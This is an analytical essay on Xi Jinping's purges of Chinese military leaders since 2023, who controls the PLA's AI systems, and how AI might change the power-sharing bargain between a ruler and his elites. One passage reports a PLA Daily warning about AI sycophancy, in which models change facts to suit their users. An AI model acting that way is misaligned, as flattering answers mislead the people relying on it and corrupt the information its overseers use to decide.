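The purge began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. Later that year Xi dismissed the defence minister, Li Shangfu. In June 2024 the party expelled Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) quotes the charges that both had solicited "huge sums of money" and that Li had "polluted" the equipment sector, which he used to run. Both have since received death sentences with a reprieve, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

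That month Xi gathered senior officers at Yan'an, the party's former revolutionary base, and told inspectors to widen their search. Miao Hua, the military's personnel chief, was suspended in November. He Weidong, one of the CMC's two vice-chairmen, disappeared from public view in March 2025. In October the party expelled him, Miao and seven other officers.

Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman, was now the most powerful general left. He had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, his father had been a close friend of Xi's father, and many analysts considered him Xi's closest ally in the army. On January 24, 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. *PLA purges intensify* (Bishop, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post source who said that investigators had detained Zhang the previous Monday. The party had kept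 silent about He for seven months, but it announced Zhang's case within five days. Bishop suspects that the leadership wanted to get ahead of the rumours. By announcing the case, the leadership also signalled to every other commander that the matter was settled, which is what a leader should want them to think according to Singh's account of coups.

The formal steps took the rest of the year. *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (Phoebe Zhang, 2026) reports that the legislature expelled another six generals in June. On August 28 Zhang Youxia and Liu lost their seats on the state's military commission, which duplicates the party's, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Politburo approved their expulsion from the party on September 21. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC,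 military* (2026) reports the official findings that the two men had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and taken bribes for promotions. Their cases then went to military prosecutors.

The Central Committee confirmed these decisions at a four-day plenum that ended on October 29. It endorsed 33 expulsions, according to Loo (2026), in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reports that 16 of the 33 were military figures. The plenum was attended by 162 full members and 117 alternates, a total of 279, compared with 315 a year earlier. The analyst Neil Thomas calculated that this was 74 percent of the committee, the lowest attendance since Mao's time, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

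The plenum gave a Politburo seat to Zhang Shengmin, the CMC's only remaining vice-chairman, but added nobody to the commission. The purge is probably not over. Nearly 20 full members who had not been expelled were also absent, and only three of them are formally under investigation, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), which relays an article in The Diplomat. In early December army units were still pledging to root out "toxic influences".

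### Confirmed and possible cases

The fullest count comes from a database kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The database runs to February 20, 2026, and covers only generals, lieutenant generals and their naval equivalents, because public information on lower ranks is too thin (CSIS, 2026). *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) uses it to count 36 officers officially purged since 2022 and another 65 possibly purged.

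In a confirmed case, the authorities have expelled the officer from the party or dismissed him from his post. In a possible case, he has usually missed important meetings he should have attended. At the October 2025 plenum, for example, 14 generals and 5 lieutenant generals were absent, not counting those the party had already expelled.

An officer's absence is weaker evidence of a purge than an expulsion, because he may be ill or under an investigation that will clear him. Wang Qiang, who commanded the Central Theatre, one of five regional commands, went missing and then reappeared before Xi replaced him. But the confirmed figure is almost certainly too low, because investigations can take up to a year and a plenum has to review the case of anyone on the Central Committee. The true number of purged officers in February was therefore probably well above 36 and somewhat below 101.

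The same caution applies to the widely quoted figure that the purge has affected 52 percent of the army's leadership positions. The political scientist Taylor Fravel derives it in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* from a total of 176 positions: the six generals' seats on the CMC, 25 posts at the next grade and 145 at the grade below that. He counts a position once if any of its holders since 2022 has been purged or gone missing, even if several have, as with the command of the Rocket Force. So the figure does not mean that half the posts are empty. It also relies heavily on the possible cases, because the 36 confirmed officers would account for only about a fifth of the positions even if each had held a different one.

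Lin and colleagues separately examined who was filling 52 key posts. Eleven had regular holders, 23 had acting ones, 12 seemed to be vacant, and there was no information on the other six.

The purge hit the highest ranks hardest. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or were promoted to that rank later, 41 (87 percent) had been purged or possibly purged. The confirmed and possible cases include 29 of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to full general from 2020 onwards.

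### Corruption and readiness

The official explanation is corruption, which fits the early cases well. Investigators traced the Rocket Force's corrupt purchasing back to its founding in 2015, and there were rumours of missiles filled with water. Wuthnow examines 43 purged officers listed in the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military. Fifteen were purged before Xi's speech at Yan'an, and 13 of those came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys equipment.

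Corruption explains much less about whom Xi chose to remove. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist writing in the CSIS collection, calls the charge against Zhang Youxia a "red herring" because everyone near the top of the army has paid, taken or tolerated bribes. Zhang Shengmin's career supports this argument. Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, points to evidence that Zhang Shengmin was under investigation for corruption in September 2023, yet the party made him a vice-chairman two years later.

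Wuthnow prefers a broader explanation. Xi has ordered the army to reach a set of goals by 2027, its centenary, including the ability to win a war over Taiwan. This is a target for capability, not a date for an invasion. On this view, the missile scandal convinced Xi that other parts of the force might have similar problems, and he began looking for them. The timing of the purges fits this explanation. Of the 25 officers who fell after the Yan'an speech, 21 came from outside the missile and equipment systems, and 16 were operational commanders, who were responsible for their forces' readiness. In 2025 inspectors had instructions to look for exercises that departed from real combat.

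The career data rule out narrow explanations better than they confirm this one. Xi would also purge officers from every service if he simply wanted every general to feel insecure. The political scientist Guoguang Wu calls this a "Stalin logic", in which the leader keeps removing possible enemies to stay dominant. Wuthnow replies that Stalin gutted his army, whereas Xi has left most senior officers in place because he needs their expertise. That may be true of the lower grades, but it is hard to reconcile with the loss of up to 41 of 47 full generals.

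The purge has also made the army less ready for now. In 2024 the army launched large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of a political provocation. In April 2025, after the Eastern Theatre had lost its commander, the army needed 19 days and produced a smaller, hastily organized drill. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025. Xi may have accepted this loss of readiness for the sake of a better army later, so it does not refute Wuthnow. But Zhang Youxia and Liu were the only members of the CMC who had fought in a war, and removing them is hard to explain as preparation for another war unless Xi thought they were obstructing him.

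### A dispute over 2027 or a challenge to Xi?

Tang (2026), in *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations*, argues that Zhang's purge was connected to the military's preparations for 2027. He compared the army newspaper's articles on Zhang with its articles on He Weidong. The newspaper accused only Zhang of obstructing the growth of combat capability, and presented only his investigation as a push towards the 2027 goal. It also demanded that everyone treat the party's military plans as settled. Tang concludes that Zhang, who was responsible for training, had disagreed with Xi about how quickly the services could learn to fight together, and that Zhang was probably right.

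This reading is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the wording of editorials. Tang says that the first editorial, on January 25, did not mention the 2027 goal, whereas Wuthnow cites the same editorial as saying that 2026 would be crucial for reaching it. The official findings of September do not clearly support Tang either, because they mention dereliction of duty but focus on cliques, disloyalty and bribes.

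The January editorial accused Zhang and Liu of having "seriously trampled upon and undermined" the chairman responsibility system, the rule that gives the CMC chairman personal authority over the armed forces. Bishop thinks this makes it sound as if Xi believed they were undermining him, at least in the military.

Nobody has published evidence that Zhang planned to remove Xi, and the party has named no plan, date or unit. A general could "trample" on the chairman's authority just by settling promotions without him, or by agreeing to a training schedule and then ignoring it. Christensen thinks the accusation that Zhang passed nuclear secrets to the CIA is probably false but useful to Xi, because no officer can defend someone accused of treason.

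Christensen doubts that the two explanations can be separated, since Xi could take a failure to meet his goals as a sign of disloyalty. Zhang's position made that more likely, because once He Weidong was gone, Zhang and Liu were the only CMC members who had commanded operations. The purge had therefore made Zhang more powerful. Khrushchev seems to have dismissed Marshal Zhukov in 1957 because Zhukov could have threatened him, not because he was plotting to. The best guess is that Xi reasoned the same way about Zhang, and that a quarrel over the army's progress prompted him to act.

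### Rivalry between networks

Many commentators have described the purge as a feud between a "Fujian clique" of officers from the old 31st Group Army, led by He Weidong and Miao Hua, and a rival group, sometimes called the "Shaanxi gang", led by Zhang Youxia.

Some evidence supports the first half of the story. Of the 43 officers on the Pentagon's list, 18 had served with He in the same command or region, and ten had a similar link with Miao. Seven had held senior posts in the Eastern Theatre, mostly while He commanded it. When He fell, three of the seven held top posts there and four had moved to jobs elsewhere. But Wuthnow found that only four of the 43, including He and Miao, had served in the 31st Group Army. Wuthnow also notes that the purge had spared He's political commissar in the Eastern Theatre, who would have been hard to keep out of a conspiracy. Most of the 43 had no known career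 link with either man. The figure of 18 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many officers who kept their jobs had similar links to He.

A feud could explain why Zhang did not protect He, but not why both of them fell. If Zhang was fighting He's network, he had won by October 2025, yet three months later he was in detention himself. Xi may well have exploited the rivalry. Saunders thinks Xi probably persuaded Zhang that he was part of the solution, then isolated him by removing other generals first. This would fit the pattern Goldring and Matthews described, in which elites let a purge go ahead because the victim leaves a vacancy.

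### How much autonomy did the army have?

Phillip Saunders, who directs research on the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, thinks the purge ended an arrangement that scholars call *conditional compliance*. Since Deng Xiaoping's time, the party had let the generals run military affairs largely as they wished in return for their political loyalty.

Xi claimed the right to decide everything, but for a decade he mostly kept to this arrangement. Each part of the force received its share of promotions, and generals who waited their turn had a chance at the top jobs. The army also investigated itself through its commissars and discipline inspectors. Xi's first purge, from 2013 to 2015, largely spared senior operational commanders, although many had been involved in the corruption.

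Saunders points out that Xi had little choice but to rely on allies inside the army, because no leader has time to run one personally. Promotion customs limited him to a small pool of senior officers, most of whom had probably paid for a post at some point. Zhang Youxia was his most important ally there. Saunders suspects that the Rocket Force scandal convinced Xi that he could no longer run the army through trusted generals and leave it to police itself. He says he can't tell whether corruption, disloyalty, disobedience or slow modernization mattered most to Xi.

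This account explains the purge's breadth better than any single motive does. Corruption, missed targets and private networks all grow where outsiders cannot inspect, so a leader who stopped trusting the army to govern itself would find all of them at once. The account also explains why Xi's own appointees had so little protection, since he had chosen them from lists the army drew up.

But the army has kept part of its autonomy. Wuthnow notes that military inspectors carried out the whole purge without civilian auditors or the Ministry of State Security, which left Xi as the only outside check. Saunders says Xi could tighten control by bringing in outside monitors, appointing younger generals, making inspections stricter, or purging officers regularly so that none stays in place for long. He expects Xi to combine younger generals with modestly stronger monitoring, but thinks the problem may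 have no solution.

### Are Xi's generals more or less likely to move against him?

Frightened generals have more reason to join a plot. Saunders warns that constant purges might drive "scared generals to seek to remove Xi". In the earlier example, an officer who got 10 points for being on the winning side and 2 for backing a leader he liked would join a plot once its chance of success, p, passed 60 percent. But that assumed he would be safe if the leader won. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that the leader will purge him anyway, in which case he would lose the 10 points. Staying loyal is then worth 5(1 − p) + 2, and he will join once p passes about 47 percent. If he puts the chance of being purged at 87 percent, the rate CSIS found among full generals, he will join at about 29 percent.

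Dozens of officers have vanished and may have been purged. The party has told the remaining generals nothing about them, which makes this fear worse because the generals cannot tell where the purge will stop. Neither promotion by Xi nor a family friendship with him has protected anyone.

But the purge has made it much harder for even a terrified officer to believe that a plot could work. China has hardly anyone left with the rank to summon the other commanders and tell them that the matter is settled. Many posts are filled by acting officers, who lack the standing to expect others to follow an unusual order. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar quoted by The Straits Times, thinks that removing Zhang's and Miao's protégés has strengthened Xi's position. The generals who replace them will probably have fewer friends across the army, because most operational commanders serve in a single region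 until late in their careers. Brian Hart, one of the CSIS contributors, suggests that Xi may favour younger officers with hands-on experience of AI systems.

The army has also lost much of its representation on the Central Committee, the one body that might lawfully remove Xi. Of the 44 officers who joined the committee in 2022, at least 16 and possibly as many as 37 had lost their seats by February 2026. A two-thirds vote in October 2025 would have required only 108 of the 162 full members present, but those members had just endorsed 33 expulsions.

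For now, the purges have probably lowered the risk of a coup more by breaking up officers' networks than they have raised it by making officers afraid. No unit is known to have resisted any of the arrests, and Lin and colleagues found that orders still pass down the chain of command and routine operations continue. Sudduth found that leaders tend to purge their highest-ranking officers when they judge the risk of a coup to be low, which also suggests the current risk is low. Leaders can misjudge that risk, though, and the protection will weaken as new commanders get to know one another, having learned from their predecessors that loyal service does not keep a general safe.

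Zhang Shengmin would struggle to rally troops, because he is a political officer who has never commanded operations and he helped destroy the careers of most of his peers. His power comes from what he knows. Saunders infers that Zhang must have informed on other generals to save himself, which is plausible but unproven. If he did, Xi has a hold over him too. Wuthnow compares Zhang to Kliment Voroshilov, the political officer who helped Stalin purge the Soviet marshals and survived.

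Wuthnow worries more that the CMC's discipline commission, now the only part of the army's supervisory system that the purge has not damaged, could become an independent power. He seems to overstate this, since the CSIS data include two of the commission's own leaders among the confirmed or possible cases. Xi also seems to have seen the danger, since in July 2026 he put another officer, Zhang Shuguang, in charge of the commission, according to ABC News' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). This should keep the vice-chairman from controlling every investigation, although NPR still described him in October as the commission's deputy secretary.

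China has a precedent for distrusting the man who runs a purge. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, President Yang Shangkun and his half-brother Yang Baibing, the CMC's secretary general, tried to push out generals who had opposed using troops. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, writes in the CSIS collection that by mid-1992 six of the seven regional commanders had been replaced and the CMC had shrunk from ten members to four. Just before that year's party congress, the Yangs lost all their military posts, and most of the officers who rose afterwards came from the side they had tried to purge.

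## Who commands the Chinese military's AI systems?

The purge left only Xi and one general active on the Central Military Commission (CMC) while the army was buying AI for nearly every part of its work. By law, Xi commands these systems, along with everything else the army owns. But he learns about the army from papers, briefings and screens that other people prepare, and the aide who oversaw much of that work for about a decade has now fallen from power too.

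### The rule that puts one man in charge

Under the *chairman responsibility system*, the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) personally holds final authority over China's armed forces. Other party committees are formally supposed to decide by majority vote, but the CMC's chairman can overrule all its other members.

The state constitution has given the chairman of the military commission personal authority since 1982, but the party constitution has done so only since 2017. Holly Snape, in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, explains that the difference mattered because the party and the state each have a commission, and different men can chair them during a transition. The two commissions normally have the same members, but the legislature confirms new members of the state commission four to six months after the party has chosen them. In the winter of 2004–05, Hu Jintao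 had taken over the party commission while Jiang Zemin still chaired the state one. If they had given conflicting orders in a crisis, Jiang could have cited a constitution that gave his office personal authority, and Hu could not. The 2017 amendment removed that ambiguity.

Xi began to tighten the rule in November 2012, the month he took over, when the CMC revised its Work Rules. The Work Rules are secret, but a Chinese journal article quotes parts of them. The chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments and the development of major weapons, and he signs every document issued in the commission's name. His vice-chairmen need his permission to hold a commission meeting or to leave Beijing to inspect troops. A 2014 document also required lower units to ask for instructions and report back, inspectors to check whether they obeyed, and staff to supply the chairman with verified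 information. Mulvenon noticed "a dramatic new emphasis" on the system at the 2017 party congress, and the next year the CMC sent six inspection teams to check whether the army was complying.

Many analysts took the January 2026 accusation that Zhang Youxia had trampled on this system to mean that he had challenged Xi's authority. Snape thinks the system does more than assert that authority, because its rules govern how information reaches the chairman and how his orders are passed down. In her view, losing five generals from the CMC damaged decision-making less than it seemed to, because the rules had already taken away much of the CMC's power. The procedure against Zhang is consistent with this view, since Xinhua attributes the reports on his case to the CMC, which by then had only two active members.

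Snape also warns that outsiders don't know whether the rules work as written. One reason to doubt that they do is that corruption in the Rocket Force seems to have surprised Xi in 2023, even though he had spent a decade building channels to bring him accurate information.

### From Xi's desk to a theatre command

Before 2016, the chairman's orders passed through four general departments whose chiefs sat on the CMC and could obstruct him. Xi replaced the departments with 15 smaller bodies, described in *Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019). The two that matter most when the chairman gives an order are the CMC's General Office, which manages the commission's papers and meetings, and the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. The CMC's General Office is separate from the party's General Office, which oversees the leaders' bodyguards. Xi also replaced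 seven military regions with five theatre commands, each of which directs the forces in one part of the country.

Suppose Xi wants the Eastern Theatre Command to start an exercise around Taiwan. The real procedure is secret, but the published structure suggests that the General Office would bring him the proposal and background papers, the Joint Staff Department would work out a plan, and Xi would sign it. The Joint Operations Command Centre, of which Xi is commander-in-chief, would then send the order to the theatre's headquarters, where the commander and political commissar would divide the work among army, navy, air and missile units. The units' reports would return by the same route.

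Snape thinks the command centre now gives Xi a more direct channel that relies less on the Joint Staff Department. That would help explain why Xi could do without the department's chief, Liu Zhenli, whose post was still empty in August 2026.

Xi acts on this route only when he signs, and staff control what happens before and after. The General Office can delay a paper for a week or cut five options to two. Planners decide which options are feasible. A duty officer at the command centre judges whether a message from the theatre is urgent enough to wake Xi. These staff also protect him, because a general who wants to deceive him has to get a false report past them.

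Xi dealt with this problem by putting a trusted aide, Zhong Shaojun, in the office. Zhong owed his career to Xi, having worked for him as a civilian official in Zhejiang province and followed him into the CMC. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*, Zhong directed the General Office from 2018 to 2024 and became a lieutenant general without any military experience. il Giornale's *Xi purga il suo “uomo ombra” nell’esercito* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, describes his job as running the office's daily work and giving Xi a direct channel of information about the army.

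Early in 2026, a single source who had been right about earlier arrests claimed that Xi had purged Zhong. Official confirmation came on August 28, when a public notice from the legislature listed Zhong among twelve deputies who had lost their seats. The notice shows that the military delegates of the CMC's General Office had dismissed him along with Zhang Youxia. Reuters' *China removes two top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) and Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) both reported his removal. The notice gives no reason but uses the word for dismissal, which makes an ordinary retirement very unlikely.

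Zhong's fall is certain, but its cause is unknown. He may have taken bribes, kept things from Xi, or grown too close to generals whom Xi no longer trusted. In any of these cases, Xi had chosen a man he had known since his years in Zhejiang for a post through which information reached him, and he still could not be sure whom to rely on.

### What the army is buying

Chinese military writers call their goal an "intelligentized" force, one that relies on AI for sensing, planning, command and weapons. The best public evidence of what this involves comes from *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public invitations to bid on a contract) that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with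 a language model, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

| What the army asked for | What it would do | Main input | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warning tools | Predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters | News, social media and business data | Leaders and planners |
| Target recognition | Find and track ships, submarines, vehicles and satellites | Cameras, radar, sonar and satellites | Officers |
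| Personnel monitoring | Score people by the apps and websites they use | Phones and internet accounts | Security staff |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | Coordinate them over more than 200 miles | Sensors and radio links | Operators, with some decisions probably left to the software |

The requests in the first three rows are for *decision support*, in which software sorts information or recommends something and a person decides what to do. The last row comes closer to autonomy, because nobody can steer 80 aircraft individually. None of these requests shows a Chinese AI system that gives orders to troops on its own authority or decides by itself to open fire.

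The study by Probasco and colleagues probably understates autonomy because it leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. At a parade in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) also describes vehicles that can support troops in combat and robot dogs that run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. These machines can move or search without constant steering, but a parade doesn't show how much they operate without human decisions in the field.

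Requests are also weak evidence of what the army uses. Most of the contracts were small, and many had to be finished in three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The study excludes classified projects, and outsiders don't know which prototypes worked.

Some of the systems are meant to monitor people inside China. One request was for a tool to screen the online accounts of thousands of people, and another was for "scoring of and early warning about personnel". Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. A third request was for face-recognition cameras combined with visitor terminals that would exchange data with the police ministry's network in real time. If the army installed such terminals at its headquarters, police officials might be able to see which generals were visiting one another.

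### Does Xi want AI to make up for his officers?

The same three researchers extended their argument in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026), concluding that China's leaders do not fully trust the army's chain of command and may look to decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), Meia Nouwens similarly writes that if corruption continues among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal ones.

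A good planning tool helps a loyal commander who has never fought a war, but it does not stop a disloyal one, who can ignore its advice or use it for his own plans. To bypass him, an AI system would have to send orders directly to his units or control their weapons, and Nouwens describes AI-enabled command as still far off. AI models have improved a great deal since she wrote in October 2025, but better models do not remove the other obstacles she names, including a lack of trustworthy data.

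The purchases aren't enough to establish Xi's motive. American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces also use decision-support systems, mainly because they have more sensor data than people can read. The requests in the CSET study date from 2023 and 2024, before Xi had removed most of his senior operational commanders. The claim about inexperience is better supported, because Probasco and colleagues find that the Chinese military itself sees these systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

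Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, compares that claim with articles in the military's newspaper, the PLA Daily. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and identified about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision on operations using AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

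Lim searched the full Chinese text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted if it contained language that left the final decision or responsibility with a person, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody read and classified the articles one by one. The method therefore measures how often the newspaper uses such language, and it could count an article that only describes another country's doctrine. The newspaper belongs to the CMC, so, as Lim acknowledges, it can't show what officers think in private.

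The rise partly reflects growth in coverage. Articles that mentioned AI or uncrewed systems increased from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share of them affirming the commander's authority rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. About two-thirds of the increase would have happened if the newspaper had kept repeating the formula at its 2018 rate. The figures do support Lim's more modest point that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the formula.

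Lim's evidence shows that the army has not publicly handed command to AI, but not how much of the thinking commanders will leave to it. Lim goes too far in inferring that the leadership is imposing substitution on an army whose stated position rejects it. Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper and could have changed its line at any time in the past eight years. The stated position is also compatible with heavy reliance on machines. A newly promoted theatre commander who approves whichever plan the software ranks first still has the final authority, and his conduct would be consistent with all 153 articles.

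Lim is more persuasive about the vacancies on the Central Military Commission, which Xi could have filled at a single plenum. He suggests that Xi either accepts the damage or sees the commission as increasingly ceremonial now that authority runs through Xi and his personal staff.

### Reports and sensors

The main objection to the substitution idea is that the data is unreliable. In early 2025, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* noted that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders, which weakens planning that relies on AI. Lim connects the problem to the purge. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that his unit is ready. His report goes into the readiness files, which then train the software meant to correct for unreliable officers.

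More data does not correct this kind of error. Suppose 40 brigade commanders each rate their unit's readiness out of 100, with honest mistakes of about 10 points in either direction. Averaging the 40 reports cuts the error to under 2 points (10/√40). If every commander also adds 15 points out of fear, the average will be 15 points too high no matter how many reports the software collects. It will still look precise because the reports agree.

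The leadership knows that officers fake results. In late 2025 the CMC issued disciplinary rules that warn units against faking combat readiness or training results. The PLA Daily printed the Chinese term for data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. It also ran some 340 articles over the whole period on the quality of data for AI. Yet Lim found no article suggesting that frightened officers might corrupt the data on which military AI depends. He notes that officers may not have seen the connection, or may have seen it but been unable to publish it in a newspaper that answers to Xi. The second explanation is much more likely, since the connection is not hard to see. But even if officers see the problem, the army cannot openly discuss a remedy.

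The objection applies mainly to systems that depend on human reports, such as tools that assess readiness, supplies or personnel. Lim exempts those that depend on sensors. A brigade commander's fear does not affect software that recognizes a submarine from sonar recordings. Sensors can also expose false reports, because fuel use, engine hours and satellite pictures show whether an exercise took place. Lim does not consider this use, and it weakens his conclusion that tighter political control must mean poorer data for the AI.

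The difference between an AI system that relies on sensors and one that relies on reports matters a great deal to a leader worried about his own generals. In 1976 Hua Guofeng could only worry about what a tank division near Beijing might do. Xi could learn from sensors within minutes that such a division had left its barracks, whereas a system that relied on reports would show him that its commissar had certified its loyalty. No sensor measures whether a commander would obey an order to move against the leadership, or how he would behave if he thought Xi was losing.

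AI can add another distortion by telling users what they want to hear. In *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, Liu describes a PLA Daily article of June 2026 about models that change the facts to suit their users. Developers train many models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A staff officer can compare such a model's answer with what his colleagues tell him, but Xi's colleagues have good reason to agree with him, so he might mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

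### Real command or a new dependence?

AI will probably give Xi more control over distant units and make him more dependent on the people who set up his systems. Phillip Saunders has argued that chairmen relied on trusted generals because no leader has time to run an army himself. Software could change that by reading every unit's reports, comparing them with sensor data and showing Xi where an order has stalled. With a direct channel to lower units, he could also bypass a theatre commander who was delaying his orders.

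The chairman still couldn't look at everything. The reporting rules already push decisions upward, which Snape notes can create logjams. Reviewing 200 requests a day at three minutes each would take him ten hours, so someone has to decide which few he sees. For about a decade, Zhong could do much of that sorting. If software takes it over, the power passes to whoever chooses which sources it uses, which events it treats as normal and which warnings it ranks first.

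The chairman responsibility system does not clearly cover these choices. Xi must approve major weapons projects, but raising the threshold for a warning or dropping a source of data is not a major project. A technician in the Joint Staff Department or at a contractor could make such a change on a colonel's authority, and Xi would probably never hear of it. Even if he were asked to approve it, he would have to rely on someone else to explain what it did.

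The way the army buys AI limits this risk for now. It has ordered many small systems from many companies, including commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, so no single team decides what all of them show. Xi doesn't command them in detail either, because the units that bought them configure them. A single command system for the whole army would let him control far more, and would put the few people who maintained it in a position like Zhong's.

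Xi at least knew Zhong, and could question and dismiss him. He is unlikely to know the engineers who would configure a command system. If he dismissed them, his view of the army would still depend on their settings until another team had reviewed them, and he would have to trust that team's findings.

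## What happens to the bargain between ruler and elites when AI can do their work?

In the *power-sharing bargain*, a leader rewards his party's elites because he needs their work and because they could remove him. AI could take over part of that work and also make him harder to remove. The second change threatens the elites more, because a leader who no longer needs their work still has to keep rewarding them if they could overthrow him.

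### Why rulers share power

No court can hold a dictator to an agreement with his own Politburo. Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), starts from this problem. The dictator can use his position to gain power at his colleagues' expense, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup. But they see only part of what he does, so they can't always tell whether a new appointment is routine or a power grab. Because a coup is dangerous, they let some real power grabs pass.

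Each time a ruler takes more power and his colleagues don't resist, a later coup becomes less likely to succeed. Svolik calls a ruler *contested* while his colleagues can still credibly threaten him. If he lasts long enough, he may become *established*, and after that he usually leaves office only through death, a popular uprising or foreign intervention. Khrushchev was still contested when his colleagues removed him, whereas Mao was established by the time he destroyed Lin Biao's high command. Xi looks much closer to Mao's position than to Khrushchev's.

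About two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence (Svolik's research, cited in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016).

Dictators create bodies that could restrain them. Boix and Svolik (2009) note that even regimes without a party or legislature often have a ruling council. They argue that regular meetings let the elites check the ruler's actions, which makes them less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. Beatriz Magaloni, in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a dictator is safer from conspiracies if his promises to his clique are credible, and that a ruling party can make them credible. Both arguments assume that the elites can still punish a ruler who cheats, an ability that a Politburo could lose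 even if it kept meeting every month.

### How many supporters, how strong and how clever

The selectorate theory of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues concerns how many supporters a leader needs. The blog essay *The Dictator's Handbook* defines the *selectorate* as everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* as the part of the selectorate whose support keeps him in power.

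Suppose a leader needs the support of 100 out of 1,000 eligible officials to stay in power. A supporter who helps a rival take over has about a 10 percent chance of a place in the rival's coalition, because the rival can pick any 100 of the 1,000. If AI cuts the number needed to 20, that chance falls to 2 percent. The supporter then has more to lose by defecting, and the leader can keep more for himself.

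But this assumes that any of the 1,000 could do the remaining jobs. If the 20 have to be able to run AI systems, and only 40 people in the country can, a defector's chance of a place is 50 percent, which would make him harder to keep loyal than any of the original 100.

Forces strong enough to protect a ruler can also be strong enough to overthrow him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. Jack Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), points out that soldiers can also betray a ruler by standing aside while outsiders bring him down. Professional officers fight better, but they can hope to keep their jobs under a new government, as Egypt's generals did when they let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011. Officers who owe everything to the ruler would fall with him, so he may prefer them even when he faces a strong enemy. Armed machines could be strong without having careers to protect,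 which would remove this reason for standing aside. The danger of a coup would remain if someone other than the ruler could give them orders.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin found a similar problem with ministers in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which Gehlbach calls the first model of the *loyalty-competence trade-off* in autocracies. A competent vizier is better at judging which plots will succeed. Suppose plotters approach a vizier ten times, and three of the plots would work. A competent vizier joins those three, while a dull one can't tell which they are and joins none, because the odds are poor. Weak rulers therefore tend to choose dull viziers, and they govern worse as a result. Gehlbach is now working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the right-hand man can also try to take the ruler's place.

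### What loyalty costs

A small invented example shows how AI could change the bargain. Suppose the elites decide as a group. If they rebel, they succeed with probability p and gain a prize b, or fail and suffer a penalty c. If they stay loyal, the ruler gives them a share x. They rebel if

p × b − (1 − p) × c > x

Suppose the elites gain 10 points if they rebel and succeed, and lose 4 if they fail. With an even chance of success, rebelling is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points, so the ruler has to give them 3 points in each period. If AI cuts their chance of success to 25 percent, rebelling is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 4 = −0.5 points, and the ruler doesn't have to give them anything.

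The ruler no longer has to give the elites anything once their chance of a successful revolt falls below about 29 percent (4/14), so AI can end the bargain even if a revolt could still succeed. Surveillance alone would be enough if it exposed 43 percent of plots in time and the rest still had an even chance of success.

An established ruler gains less from AI that guards him. If Xi's colleagues put their chance of removing him at 10 percent, he already has no need to reward them for not trying, and cutting that chance to 5 percent would not change the bargain. He still rewards them mainly because he needs their work, so AI that did their work would hurt them more than AI that guarded him.

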